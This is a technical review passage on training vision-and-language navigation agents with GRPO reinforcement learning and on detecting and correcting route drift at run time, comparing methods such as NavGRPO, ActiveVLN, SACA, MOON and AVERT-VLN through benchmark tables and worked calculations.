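Suppose the agent runs four routes for the instruction "turn left at the desk and stop by the kettle", and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If two routes succeed and two fail, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

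| Route | What the agent does | Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turns at the desk, stops by the kettle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | Misses the desk, enters a side room, comes back, stops by the kettle | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | Misses the desk, stops in the side room | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| D | Misses the desk, gets stuck against a wall | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every action on a route receives the same advantage, so the update rewards the missed turn in B and penalises the correct first steps in C and D. Comparing routes partly corrects this. Missing the turn at the desk has a total advantage of −1 over three routes, while taking it has +1. In the side room, leaving has +1 and stopping has −1. One group can therefore teach the agent both to avoid the mistake and to recover from it, though with four routes the result depends heavily on chance. If a longer path lowered B's reward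 to 0.7, the advantages would be 1.31, 0.63, −0.97 and −0.97, so the update would favour A over B.

Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. Rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91 give advantages of −1 and 1, as large as those for failure and success in the example. NavGRPO, the method in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, leaves out the division for this reason. On the original R2R graph, it succeeded in 81.9 per cent of val-unseen episodes, compared with 80.2 per cent for standard GRPO.

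### Why training starts from an imitation-trained policy

If all four routes fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The agent then learns nothing from the group, whether it stopped one metre outside the goal area or never left the first room. It also learns nothing if all four routes succeed and earn the same reward.

A policy that succeeds 3 per cent of the time, like the random agent on R2R-CE, would fail all four attempts in 89 per cent of groups, and many of its few successes would be luck. At a success rate of 38.5 per cent, it would fail all four in 14 per cent of groups. Both figures assume that every instruction is equally hard, but the policy fails some instructions almost every time, so more groups are useless. In *GlanceNav* (2026), every attempt had the same outcome in about half of the GRPO groups over a whole training run, partly because the policy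 improved and more groups succeeded on every attempt.

In NavGRPO, an agent trained only by reinforcement learning reached 64.3 per cent on the R2R graph, compared with 79.4 per cent for one trained only by imitation. A route on the graph takes only four to six moves, so the gap would probably be wider in a continuous environment.

The same difficulty affects learning to recover. If a policy almost never gets back from a wrong room, every attempt in a group started there is likely to fail, and GRPO has no successes to compare with the failures. *MOON* therefore clears the history first, which doubles the recovery rate, and then uses GRPO to train its separate recovery policy on the rollouts with cleared history.

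Researchers handle useless groups in several ways. BudVLN, by He, Liu and colleagues, applies GRPO only to instructions that the policy has just completed successfully. NavGRPO stores the instructions on which all attempts fail and, once it has 200, trains on their expert routes, which brings back teacher forcing for the episodes that are hardest for the agent.

### NavGRPO and the test with forced mistakes

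NavGRPO starts from ScaleVLN, an imitation-trained agent that moves between fixed viewpoints, sees a full panorama and keeps a map of where it has been. NavGRPO samples eight routes per instruction. A successful route scores 1 if it ends exactly at the goal, falling to 0.61 at the edge of the success distance, and every route loses 0.25 for each extra shortest-path length it travels. The update also gives moves towards the goal more credit on good routes and less blame on bad ones.

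This training raised success on R2R val-unseen from 79.4 to 81.9 per cent, and SPL from 70.0 to 72.7. To test whether the agent could cope with a bad start, the researchers forced each agent to take its least probable action for the first one, two or three steps, then let it choose normally. This test used the graph of fixed viewpoints, not a continuous environment.

| Forced steps | ScaleVLN success, % | NavGRPO success, % | ScaleVLN SPL | NavGRPO SPL |
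|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.4 | 81.9 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 54.3 | 65.1 |
| 3 | 74.2 | 75.4 | 47.8 | 62.7 |

The paper's headline result is NavGRPO's 14.9-point lead over ScaleVLN in SPL after three forced steps. Its lead in success is only 1.2 points, down from 2.5 without forcing, because the forced steps lowered NavGRPO's success by 6.5 points and ScaleVLN's by 5.2. Reinforcement learning therefore made successful routes shorter but didn't reduce the drop in success after a bad start.

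NavGRPO's successful routes were shorter than ScaleVLN's after forced errors, but the size of the difference is hard to interpret. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average ratio of shortest to actual path length over the successful episodes. For a 10-metre shortest path, the ratios correspond to roughly 15.5 metres for ScaleVLN and 12.0 for NavGRPO after three forced steps, compared with about 11.3 for both without forcing. Three wrong moves added less than a metre to NavGRPO's successful routes, although a single hop to a neighbouring viewpoint and back averages about 4.5 metres, so the forced moves can't usually have taken it far in the wrong direction. Each agent's own probabilities determined its forced moves, so ScaleVLN's routes may have been longer only because it was pushed further away. Forcing both agents to the same wrong viewpoints would show whether this explains the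 difference.

A milder test has the same weakness. At each step, the agents had up to an 80 per cent chance of sampling an action instead of taking the most probable one. At 80 per cent, NavGRPO lost 2.7 points of SPL and ScaleVLN lost 8.0, while both lost just under 2 points of success rate. Sampling disturbs a confident policy less, and reinforcement learning tends to make a policy more confident.

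The researchers also transferred the agent to R2R-CE, using a separate network to propose waypoints. Success rose from 55 to 57 per cent, but they don't report forcing the agent to make mistakes there. The graph test therefore doesn't cover cases such as an agent that is facing a cupboard and needs to make half a turn.

### Whole routes in continuous buildings

In *ActiveVLN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to whole routes in R2R-CE and RxR-CE. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on about 168,000 expert routes. For reinforcement learning, they used 4,000 instructions from each benchmark and sampled four routes per instruction, with up to two rounds of sampling to find at least one success. Only successful routes earn a reward, which is meant to be larger the closer the agent stops to the goal. The printed formula does the opposite, probably by mistake.

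They also trained the same imitation policy with DAgger, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

| Training, R2R-CE | Success, % | Oracle success, % | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.5 | 42.7 | 33.7 |
| Imitation, then DAgger | 45.4 | 50.2 | 41.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 50.1 | 58.3 | 43.7 |

GRPO beat DAgger by 4.7 points, or about 86 episodes, which is nearly three standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. It also took less time, 20 hours compared with 26. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured success on val-unseen every 50 updates and saw it peak near update 350, so the GRPO figure is a little high if they reported the best version.

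To save time, they end any route that exceeds twice the expert's length and count it as a failure, which affects about 10 per cent of rollouts. Most of these would probably never have reached the goal. But the rule also gives no reward to an agent that takes a long time to find its way back from the wrong room.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that the gain from GRPO depended heavily on the form of the input. Their policy receives the episode as one growing sequence of images and actions, and it gained 11.6 points. A version that received a fresh input for each decision, without its past actions, gained only 0.6. They suggest that the growing sequence lets the result of a route influence all the earlier actions. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO gives every action on a route the same advantage with either form of input.

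Later results also contradict it as a general rule. *SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a fresh input for each decision and still gains a great deal from reinforcement learning. Its models train first by imitation, then with DAgger, and then with a GRPO-like method that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Across four models, the last stage raised the success rate by 7.5 to 10.2 points on R2R-CE and by 11.7 to 16.1 points on RxR-CE. The best model reached 76.7 per cent on R2R-CE and 80.1 per cent on RxR-CE. The policies therefore learned something from rewards that they had not learned from their DAgger data, though the last stage also used newly generated instructions in the training buildings, which may account for part of the gain.

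### Scoring single decisions

One remedy for a sparse reward is to score shorter stretches of a route. *VerNav* (2026) adds a score for each step's local progress to the score for the whole episode. *JOP-VLN* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the method that trains first on the DAgger runs with the most corrections, scores short groups of actions instead of routes. For GRPO, it takes states from DAgger runs, samples eight groups of up to four actions at each, and rewards those that match the planner's actions or produce a similar movement.

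This gives feedback on every decision, in states the policy visited. But the reward still measures agreement with the planner, so a step towards another door would earn little even if the agent could reach the goal through it. He, Zhao and colleagues use only the 20 per cent of examples on which the policy was least certain, because a confident policy gives eight identical answers, with no contrast to learn from.

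| Training, R2R-CE | Success, % | Oracle success, % | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | 60.1 | 44.4 |
| Then DAgger | 64.4 | 75.9 | 57.1 |
| Then more DAgger | 68.1 | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| Or then GRPO | 67.5 | 74.0 | 62.8 |
| Or then both, most-corrected runs first | 69.9 | 76.4 | 64.9 |

The last three rows are alternative third stages that start from the same policy. DAgger's first round produced by far the largest gain, 14.5 points. After that round, more DAgger and GRPO did about equally well, differing by 11 episodes. Training on both losses at once beat more DAgger by 1.8 points, only slightly more than one standard error. Scoring actions against the planner thus seems to raise the success rate little more than further labels would, although the improvement in SPL is larger.

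Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let’s Reward Step-by-Step*, keep whole routes but try to find where each failure began. Their method, SACA, extracts a list of landmarks from the instruction, such as glass doors, island, kitchen and microwave. Existing vision models then score how clearly each image shows the next landmark, and the first image below a threshold marks the divergence point. SACA uses it in two ways:

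- If a group contains a success, the agent returns to the divergence point of each failure that went well for at least half its length, and tries up to three new endings. The policy learns to imitate the endings that succeed.
- If every route fails, SACA ranks the failures by their landmark scores, so they no longer all have an advantage of 0. The policy also imitates the best failure up to its divergence point, and there learns to prefer the planner's action.

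| Training | R2R-CE success, % | R2R-CE oracle success, % | RxR-CE success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 52.8 | 62.5 | 48.6 |
| GRPO with a reward for success only | 54.1 | 55.3 | 49.9 |
| With landmark scores | 55.4 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| And learning from all-failure groups | 58.2 | 64.1 | 56.4 |
| And new endings | 60.3 | 64.9 | 60.3 |

Learning from all-failure groups added 2.8 points on R2R-CE and 4.6 on RxR-CE, where routes are longer and a success-only reward provides less training signal. The comparison with imitation is weaker because the baseline's scores are identical to those Li and colleagues list for StreamVLN, so they may be published results for a different policy rather than SACA's starting scores. Plain GRPO's gain of 1.3 points is also far below the 11.6 in *ActiveVLN*, so the table may understate what a well-tuned success-only reward can achieve.

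Li and colleagues report that about 73 per cent of failed episodes go well for more than half of their length. This figure relies on their landmark scores, which can be low on an ordinary stretch of hallway even when the agent hasn't deviated. With their settings, if the detector doesn't find the landmark in an image, the image's overall similarity to the landmark's name must exceed 0.83 to pass. An agent walking correctly down a hall towards a desk that isn't yet in view could easily fail that test. Researchers could use the simulator to check the divergence points against the agent's actual distance from the route.

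### Arriving, recovering or stopping

Dividing the success rate by the oracle success rate gives the share of runs reaching the goal in which the agent also stopped there. This separates improvements in stopping from improvements in reaching the goal.

| Method | Starting policy | Gain in success, points | Gain in oracle success, points | Arrivals with a correct stop, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiveVLN | Imitation | 11.6 | 15.6 | 90 → 86 |
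| SimpleVLN, 4B (Qwen3-VL) | After DAgger | 8.4 | 5.1 | 88 → 93 |
| JOP-VLN, GRPO only | After DAgger | 3.1 | −1.9 | 85 → 91 |
| SACA, full method | Imitation baseline | 7.5 | 2.4 | 84 → 93 |
| NavGRPO, on the graph | Imitation | 2.5 | 1.7 | 91 → 92 |

Systems differ in whether training mainly helps the agent reach the goal area or stop there correctly. ActiveVLN's whole gain came from reaching the goal area more often, and its agent became slightly worse at stopping there. SACA and JOP-VLN mainly improved stopping, although their designers present them as ways to correct drift. SimpleVLN improved both. A policy that has already had DAgger training starts out reaching the goal area more often, so it has relatively more to gain from better stopping. The training method also matters. *GlanceNav* compares GRPO with a variant called Counterfactual Rewind on all 1,839 R2R-CE episodes and finds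 that the variant mainly helps the agent reach the goal area, with no change in how reliably it stops.

More arrivals could mean fewer first errors or better recovery, and these figures don't show which. NavGRPO's results after forced mistakes come closest to separating the two, and they show no improvement in the chance of recovering. Hou and colleagues also found that off-route episodes still often end in failure for several policies, including some trained with reinforcement learning. A better test could compare the three versions of the ActiveVLN policy by counting how often each leaves and returns to the route on the same episodes, then restarting all three from the same off-route positions, with histories recorded from the same wrong turns.

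### What a reward for reaching the goal leaves out

A reward based on the final distance doesn't measure whether the agent followed the instruction. An agent told to pass through the dining room gets the full reward even if it goes round it, and so does one that stops beside the wrong couch, if that couch is within 3 metres of the goal. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried adding a reward for staying close to the expert's path, measured by nDTW. Success fell from 48.1 to 46.3 per cent with a small weight on fidelity and to 44.4 with a larger one. Leaving out the fidelity reward may do less harm in practice than one would expect. SimpleVLN's agents were trained without one, yet their nDTW on RxR-CE rose by 5 to 13 points, probably because following the instruction is the most reliable way to find the goal.

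Rewarding each step for getting closer to the goal causes a different problem, because a correct move on an indirect route can take the agent further away. Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance, so the twelve actions of a half turn, which an agent in the wrong room needs most, earn no reward for progress. Collisions don't affect these rewards either unless they prevent success. In R2R-CE an agent can slide along a wall without penalty, so reinforcement learning could teach it to rely on sliding.

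### From the simulator to a robot

The method needs many attempts from identical starting points and a reward based on the agent's true position. A simulator provides both. ActiveVLN ran 32 routes per update, or about 11,200 by update 350. If a physical robot took two minutes per route, including the return to the start, the same training would take about 370 hours, with someone present to deal with failures. DAgger also needs rollouts, but it gets a label at every step.

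Researchers therefore train in simulation and transfer the result. The policy learns to recover from its own mistakes with the simulator's movements and images, but a real robot's slips and delays lead to states it didn't meet in training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues set their robot's camera at 1.25 metres to match the simulator and show successful examples in offices and a laboratory, but give no success rate. He, Zhao and colleagues collected ten routes at each test site and trained on them before testing their four-legged robot there. Its failures were mostly on long instructions in places with several similar landmarks, such as a corridor with many doors, where it sometimes went through the wrong one.

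## Detecting and correcting drift while the agent is running

DAgger, recovery paths and reinforcement learning all change the policy before deployment. The trained agent will still leave the route in some episodes, and a run-time system can help only if it detects the drift. Since the agent does not have the reference route, it has to infer drift from the instruction, its images and its own actions.

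If a deviation goes undetected, the agent usually fails as it would have anyway, but a false alarm can spoil a good run. In the restart experiments, clearing the history spoiled the runs of many agents that were still on the route.

### Scoring partial routes and going back

Ke and colleagues built a run-time remedy in 2019 for agents on the original graph of viewpoints. Their method, FAST, treats navigation as a search and can use a policy that someone else has trained:

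1. At each viewpoint, list the best next moves. Each move, added to the path that led there, makes a partial route.
2. Score each partial route by adding up the policy's scores for its actions, and keep all the partial routes in a queue.
3. Either continue from the current viewpoint, or go back to the partial route with the highest score and take its next move.
4. Stop when the policy chooses to stop. In a longer version, explore a fixed number of viewpoints and let a second network pick the likeliest goal among them.

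The scores in step 2 are the policy's raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. The probabilities at a viewpoint must add up to 1, so one option can get a fairly high probability even when they all fit the instruction badly. The raw scores stay low in that case, so the wrong route scores worse than the alternatives the agent passed over earlier.

On val-unseen in the original R2R, the two versions gave very different results:

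| Agent | Success, % | SPL | Distance travelled, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 47 | 41 | 12.6 |
| FAST, going back only when the best move would revisit a viewpoint | 56 | 43 | 21.2 |
| FAST, always moving to the best-scoring partial route | 63 | 2 | 224.4 |

The cautious version raised the success rate by 9 percentage points but added 8.6 metres of travel. The thorough version raised it by 16 points, but a robot moving at half a metre per second would need seven and a half minutes to carry out one instruction.

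### What going back costs a robot

On the graph, an agent that backtracks returns to exactly the viewpoint it left. In R2R-CE, an agent that has gone 2 metres down the wrong corridor needs twelve actions to turn around, eight to walk back and up to twelve more to face its original direction. The total of up to 32 actions is more than half the number in an average route. The agent also gets no position reading, so it may not end up where it started.

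In *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*, Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a wheeled robot that drives back to the last place where its detector detected no deviation. The robot tracks its position by combining data from a camera, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and uses printed markers to fix the coordinate system. A small separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, steers it around obstacles on the way back.

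Over ten indoor runs, the position estimate drifted by a median of 8 centimetres and a mean of 33 centimetres. Outdoors, the median was 38 centimetres and the mean was 73. In a simulated field of dense obstacles, the steering network reached its target in 87.3 per cent of runs and hit something in 10.6 per cent, so the robot could also collide with something on the return trip. Jeong and colleagues show sequences in which the physical robot avoids a pedestrian and returns to an earlier position, but they give no success rate for the complete system.

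Even after a perfect return, a policy that always takes its most probable action will repeat its mistake if it receives the same image and history. FAST avoids this by taking a different move from its queue. The robot's navigation model keeps its old context after the return, which Jeong and colleagues acknowledge can cause repeated errors.

### How MOON detects that the agent is lost

*MOON* leaves the agent where it is and changes the policy's input. It adds two small sets of weights to a frozen policy, one for a judge that flags drift and one for a recovery policy that then takes over. Together they increase the parameter count by 0.81 per cent and the time per action by 1.8 per cent. The frozen policy is a version of NaVIDA built on a newer 4-billion-parameter model. Its training data already included about 760,000 DAgger samples, so any gain from *MOON* is in addition to the effect of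 corrective training.

At each decision, the judge receives the instruction, up to nine images spread over the episode, the last twelve actions, and the actions the policy is about to take. It outputs a probability for "lost" and one for "OK".

The training labels follow the stricter criterion described earlier, under which an agent is "lost" if it is off the route now and at half or more of the check points 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 steps ahead. An agent that cuts a corner and is back within 2 metres of the route after five steps is off the route at only one check point, so its label is "OK". An agent that spends the next 15 steps in a side room gets the label "lost". Training used about 200,000 decisions from the policy's own rollouts, half with each label.

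A single reading can be wrong, so the alarm depends on an average. For each decision, the system computes

$$m_t = \log\frac{p(\text{lost})}{p(\text{OK})}$$

and averages $m_t$ over the last three decisions. Suppose that the probability of "lost" is 0.80, then 0.95, then 0.98, with the rest going to "OK". The three values of $m_t$ are 1.39, 2.94 and 3.89, with an average of 2.74. This exceeds the R2R-CE threshold of 2.54 and raises the alarm. A single reading of 0.98 between two readings of 0.20 gives an average of only 0.37.

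### Setting a threshold that limits false alarms

*MOON* sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out cases to limit an error rate. The frozen policy runs on routes that the judge did not train on, and the method keeps the $n$ episodes that the policy completes. For each of these, it records the highest average score in the episode, which is the closest the run came to an alarm. Any alarm in these episodes would be false. If the target false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ and the recorded scores in ascending order are $Z_{(1)}, \dots, Z_{(n)}$, the threshold is

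$$\tau = Z_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 19 completed episodes and a target of 10 per cent, $k$ is 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new episode that the policy would complete comes from the same population, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions relative to the 19 old scores. Two of these positions lie above the threshold, one between the two highest scores and one above them both, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent. For R2R-CE, *MOON* used 635 completed episodes, and the threshold was the 573rd-lowest score.

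The guarantee requires new episodes to resemble the held-out routes. Those routes were in the training buildings, while val-unseen uses new buildings, and the false-alarm rate there was 13.0 per cent instead of the target of 10. On RxR-CE it was 8.0 per cent for a target of 7.5. The method also does not guarantee how many deviations the judge will detect.

### Handing over to the recovery policy

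When the score first exceeds the threshold, the system deletes the visual history and keeps only the instruction and the current image. The recovery policy then controls the agent until the episode ends, building a new history. The system raises at most one alarm per episode, and allowing a second one brought no improvement.

The recovery policy was trained with GRPO on 2,560 alarm states, with eight attempts from each. The reward was 0 for a failed attempt and between 0.3 and 1 for a successful one, depending on how direct its path was from the alarm to the goal. About a quarter of the states in the training pool came from episodes that the frozen policy would have completed, so the recovery policy also practised finishing a run after a false alarm.

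Copying a planner from the same kind of state produced a success rate of 62.9 per cent on R2R-CE, below the frozen policy's 63.8. *MOON* attributes this to the planner heading for a goal that the policy cannot see once its history is gone. DAgger labels can have the same defect, but here the policy has even less information.

### What the alarms gained and lost

| Val-unseen | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
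| Success of the frozen policy, % | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| Success with judge and recovery policy, % | 69.0 | 70.9 |
| SPL of the frozen policy | 59.0 | 55.9 |
| SPL with judge and recovery policy | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| Alarms in episodes the frozen policy fails | 375 of 666 | 589 of 1,286 |
| Failures rescued | 164 | 317 |
| Alarms in episodes the frozen policy completes | 152 of 1,173 | 190 of 2,383 |
| Successes broken | 68 | 97 |

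On R2R-CE, raising an alarm turned 44 per cent of the runs that would have failed into successes, and 45 per cent of those that would have succeeded into failures. An alarm therefore improves the expected success rate if the run is at least slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. The judge's alarms were well above this threshold, since 71 per cent of them came in runs that would have failed.

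A stronger policy would gain less from the monitor, because it has fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break. If the monitor rescued the same share of failures and broke the same share of successes, the gain would shrink from 5.2 points to 1.3 for a policy that succeeds 76.7 per cent of the time, as the best one by Hong, Cai and colleagues does. At about 81 per cent, the gain would disappear. A higher threshold could preserve some of it, so anyone adding such a monitor to a better policy should recalibrate it first.

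*MOON* also tested how much the timing of the alarm matters. A random trigger raised as many alarms as the judge, at similar points in the episodes. A ground-truth trigger fired at the first step more than 2 metres from the reference route.

| R2R-CE success, % | History cleared, frozen policy continues | History cleared, recovery policy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | 58.2 | 60.4 |
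| Judge | 65.6 | 69.0 |
| Ground-truth trigger | 69.0 | 71.2 |

The agent did worse when the recovery policy was triggered at random than when it had no alarm, so the gain depends on triggering the policy at the right moment. Letting the policy act from the first step also hurt performance, at 59.9 per cent.

*MOON* concludes from the ground-truth result that the remaining room for improvement lies in detection, but better detection at 2 metres would solve only a small part of the problem. The judge raises no alarm in 43.7 per cent of failures, and its alarms come a median of 13 steps after the deviation begins on R2R-CE (3.25 metres if every step is forward) and 21 on RxR-CE. Yet the ground-truth trigger, which fires immediately, adds only 2.2 points to the judge's result and still leaves 28.8 per cent of episodes failing. Preventing the remaining failures would require a better recovery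 policy, a warning before the agent has strayed 2 metres, or a remedy for failures that involve no large drift.

### How firm these gains are

The improvement over the frozen policy is far too large to be chance on either benchmark. Its exact size is less certain, because *MOON* chose the target false-alarm rate on val-unseen, the same episodes it reports. The other rates it tried gave 66.9 to 67.9 per cent on R2R-CE, and 67.0 and 67.8 per cent on RxR-CE. All beat the frozen policy, but on RxR-CE the gain falls from 6.0 points to between 2 and 3. More reassuringly, when *MOON* repeatedly chose the rate on ten of the eleven R2R-CE buildings and tested it on the eleventh, it arrived at the reported rate ten times out of eleven.

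Clearing the history seems to matter less than the earlier restart experiments would suggest. Without it, the judge and the recovery policy together still reached 67.4 per cent on R2R-CE, a loss of 1.6 points that is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). In another comparison, a recovery policy that kept the full history in both training and use scored 67.8 per cent at its last checkpoint, against 68.1 for the version with clearing. A policy that has trained on recovery can evidently cope with a long history from a failed run, unlike the policies in the restart experiments.

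Clearing the history does make training more efficient. At the start of training, at least one of eight attempts succeeded from 50.8 per cent of alarm states when the history was cleared and from 22.7 per cent when it was kept. Clearing it therefore gives GRPO more than twice as many groups with a success to learn from.

Without retraining, the same judge and recovery policy raised success from 40.7 to 57.2 per cent on a benchmark where the agent must find a named type of object. That task has no reference route to deviate from, so the gain could mean either that the judge responds to something more general, such as unproductive wandering, or that the recovery policy is better at searching. The test doesn't show which. All of *MOON*'s experiments took place in simulation.

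### Judging deviation by meaning

The monitor in *AVERT-VLN* checks whether the agent's behavior conflicts with the instruction, rather than how far the agent is from the route. To create training examples of such conflicts, a program overrides an agent's choice of target in the simulator. The agent then either keeps searching when its next subgoal is already in view or heads for a wrong target. Each error can involve either a region, such as a room, or a single object, so there are four kinds of error. The monitor is a separate 4-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 of these faulty runs and 40,000 normal ones. It writes a short diagnosis of the agent's progress, followed by a verdict, while the agent keeps moving.

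The monitor is not yet reliable. The test set contains 1,095 pairs of states from people following RxR instructions. One state in each pair comes from a failed attempt and the other from the correct route at the same stage. The monitor detected 63.4 per cent of the lost states, and 56.1 per cent of the states it labelled lost were in fact lost. Since half the states are lost, these figures imply that it also mislabelled about 50 per cent of the good ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 59.5, the highest of the 18 models tested, but labelling every state lost would score 66.7.

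In *AVERT-VLN*, an alarm stops the agent and calls a remote operator, who points to a place in the image or gives a turning command. A false alarm therefore mainly wastes the operator's time, whereas such a monitor would be dangerous if each alarm deleted the agent's history. With the operator's help, the success rates of three existing policies rose by 6.8 to 14.5 points on R2R-CE and 2.1 to 8.3 on RxR-CE. Corrections can make the path much longer, and one policy's SPL on R2R-CE fell from 52.1 to 28.7. The best system reached 76.2 per cent success on R2R-CE, but this is not comparable with *MOON*'s 69.0 because part of it is due to the operator.

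The operator's corrections also serve as training data. The method returns to the last point the monitor approved, pairs the operator's choice there with the policy's own, and trains the policy to prefer the operator's. This raised one policy's success rate without help at run time on RxR-CE from 52.9 to 55.0 per cent, while further ordinary training raised it to 53.4. The 1.6-point difference between the two methods is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

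### Reading the policy's attention

Jeong and colleagues avoid training a monitor by looking for signs of drift inside NaVILA, which has 1,024 attention heads. Each head computes weights that determine how strongly one part of the input draws on another, such as how much an image draws on each word of the instruction. In a few heads, these weights follow the agent's progress, with early images drawing mainly on the first words of the instruction and later images on the last. When the agent goes wrong, these weights tend to spread over many words.

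The detector measures the spread of attention, as entropy, in the three attention heads that best separated normal from faulty runs on the training routes. It divides the current value by the average over the previous ten decisions and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds 0.95 for nine decisions in a row. Jeong and colleagues describe a high ratio as a sudden dispersal of attention, but because the threshold is below 1, even a constant spread sets off the alarm. In practice, the detector responds when attention has not narrowed for a while.

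On R2R-CE val-unseen, the attention detector caught 41.9 per cent of faulty episodes and raised false alarms in 9.6 per cent of normal ones. The abstract's figures of 44.6 and 11.7 per cent come from buildings seen in training. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving caught 29.6 per cent, with 5.9 per cent false alarms. On RxR-CE, the attention detector caught only 32.7 per cent. *MOON*'s trained judge raised alarms in about 48 per cent of failures on R2R-CE, at a false-alarm rate of 9.4 per cent. The two studies use different policies and define a faulty episode differently, so the comparison is rough, but reading the attention heads seems to be only a little less accurate than using a trained judge, and it requires training no new weights.

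Waiting for nine decisions is a bigger drawback. The faulty part of an episode lasted a median of 9 to 10 decisions, so if the count starts when the agent goes wrong, the alarm comes when a typical episode is nearly over. On the physical robot, each decision took about 4.0 seconds, so nine took more than half a minute. The detector accounted for only 0.05 seconds of each decision.

### Correcting the plan before moving

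Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SC2-WM*, try to correct the agent before it moves. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts how its situation will change after an action. At each step, the agent summarises its situation as a vector $s_t$ and picks a provisional action. The world model predicts the next vector, $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$, and a further network $\psi$ uses the predicted change to revise the current vector:

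$$\Delta_t = \tilde{s}_{t+1} - s_t, \qquad s_t^{(\Delta)} = \psi(s_t, \Delta_t)$$

The agent then chooses its real action from $s_t^{(\Delta)}$. During training, the network learns to predict the expert's action from both the original and the revised vector. If the revision greatly changes the action probabilities, the agent also updates the world model during the episode, using its own predictions as the training signal.

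Yao and colleagues call this closed-loop feedback, but the agent compares a prediction with its present state, before it has seen any result. $\Delta_t$ therefore does not measure error, which an ordinary feedback controller finds by comparing the result of an action with a target. If the agent has already mistaken a table in a side room for the desk in the instruction, the prediction starts from the same mistake, and the revised plan may lead to the same table. The method is better suited to catching a poor next move than to detecting that the agent has been lost for some time.

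*MOON* reports success rates of 66.0 per cent on R2R-CE and 60.0 per cent on RxR-CE for this agent, compared with 57.0 and 54.8 per cent for ETPNav. Both agents use panoramic images, depth and a reading of their own movement, which the single-camera policies lack. The two agents differ in more than the correction step, so the gap in success rates doesn't show how much the correction contributes.
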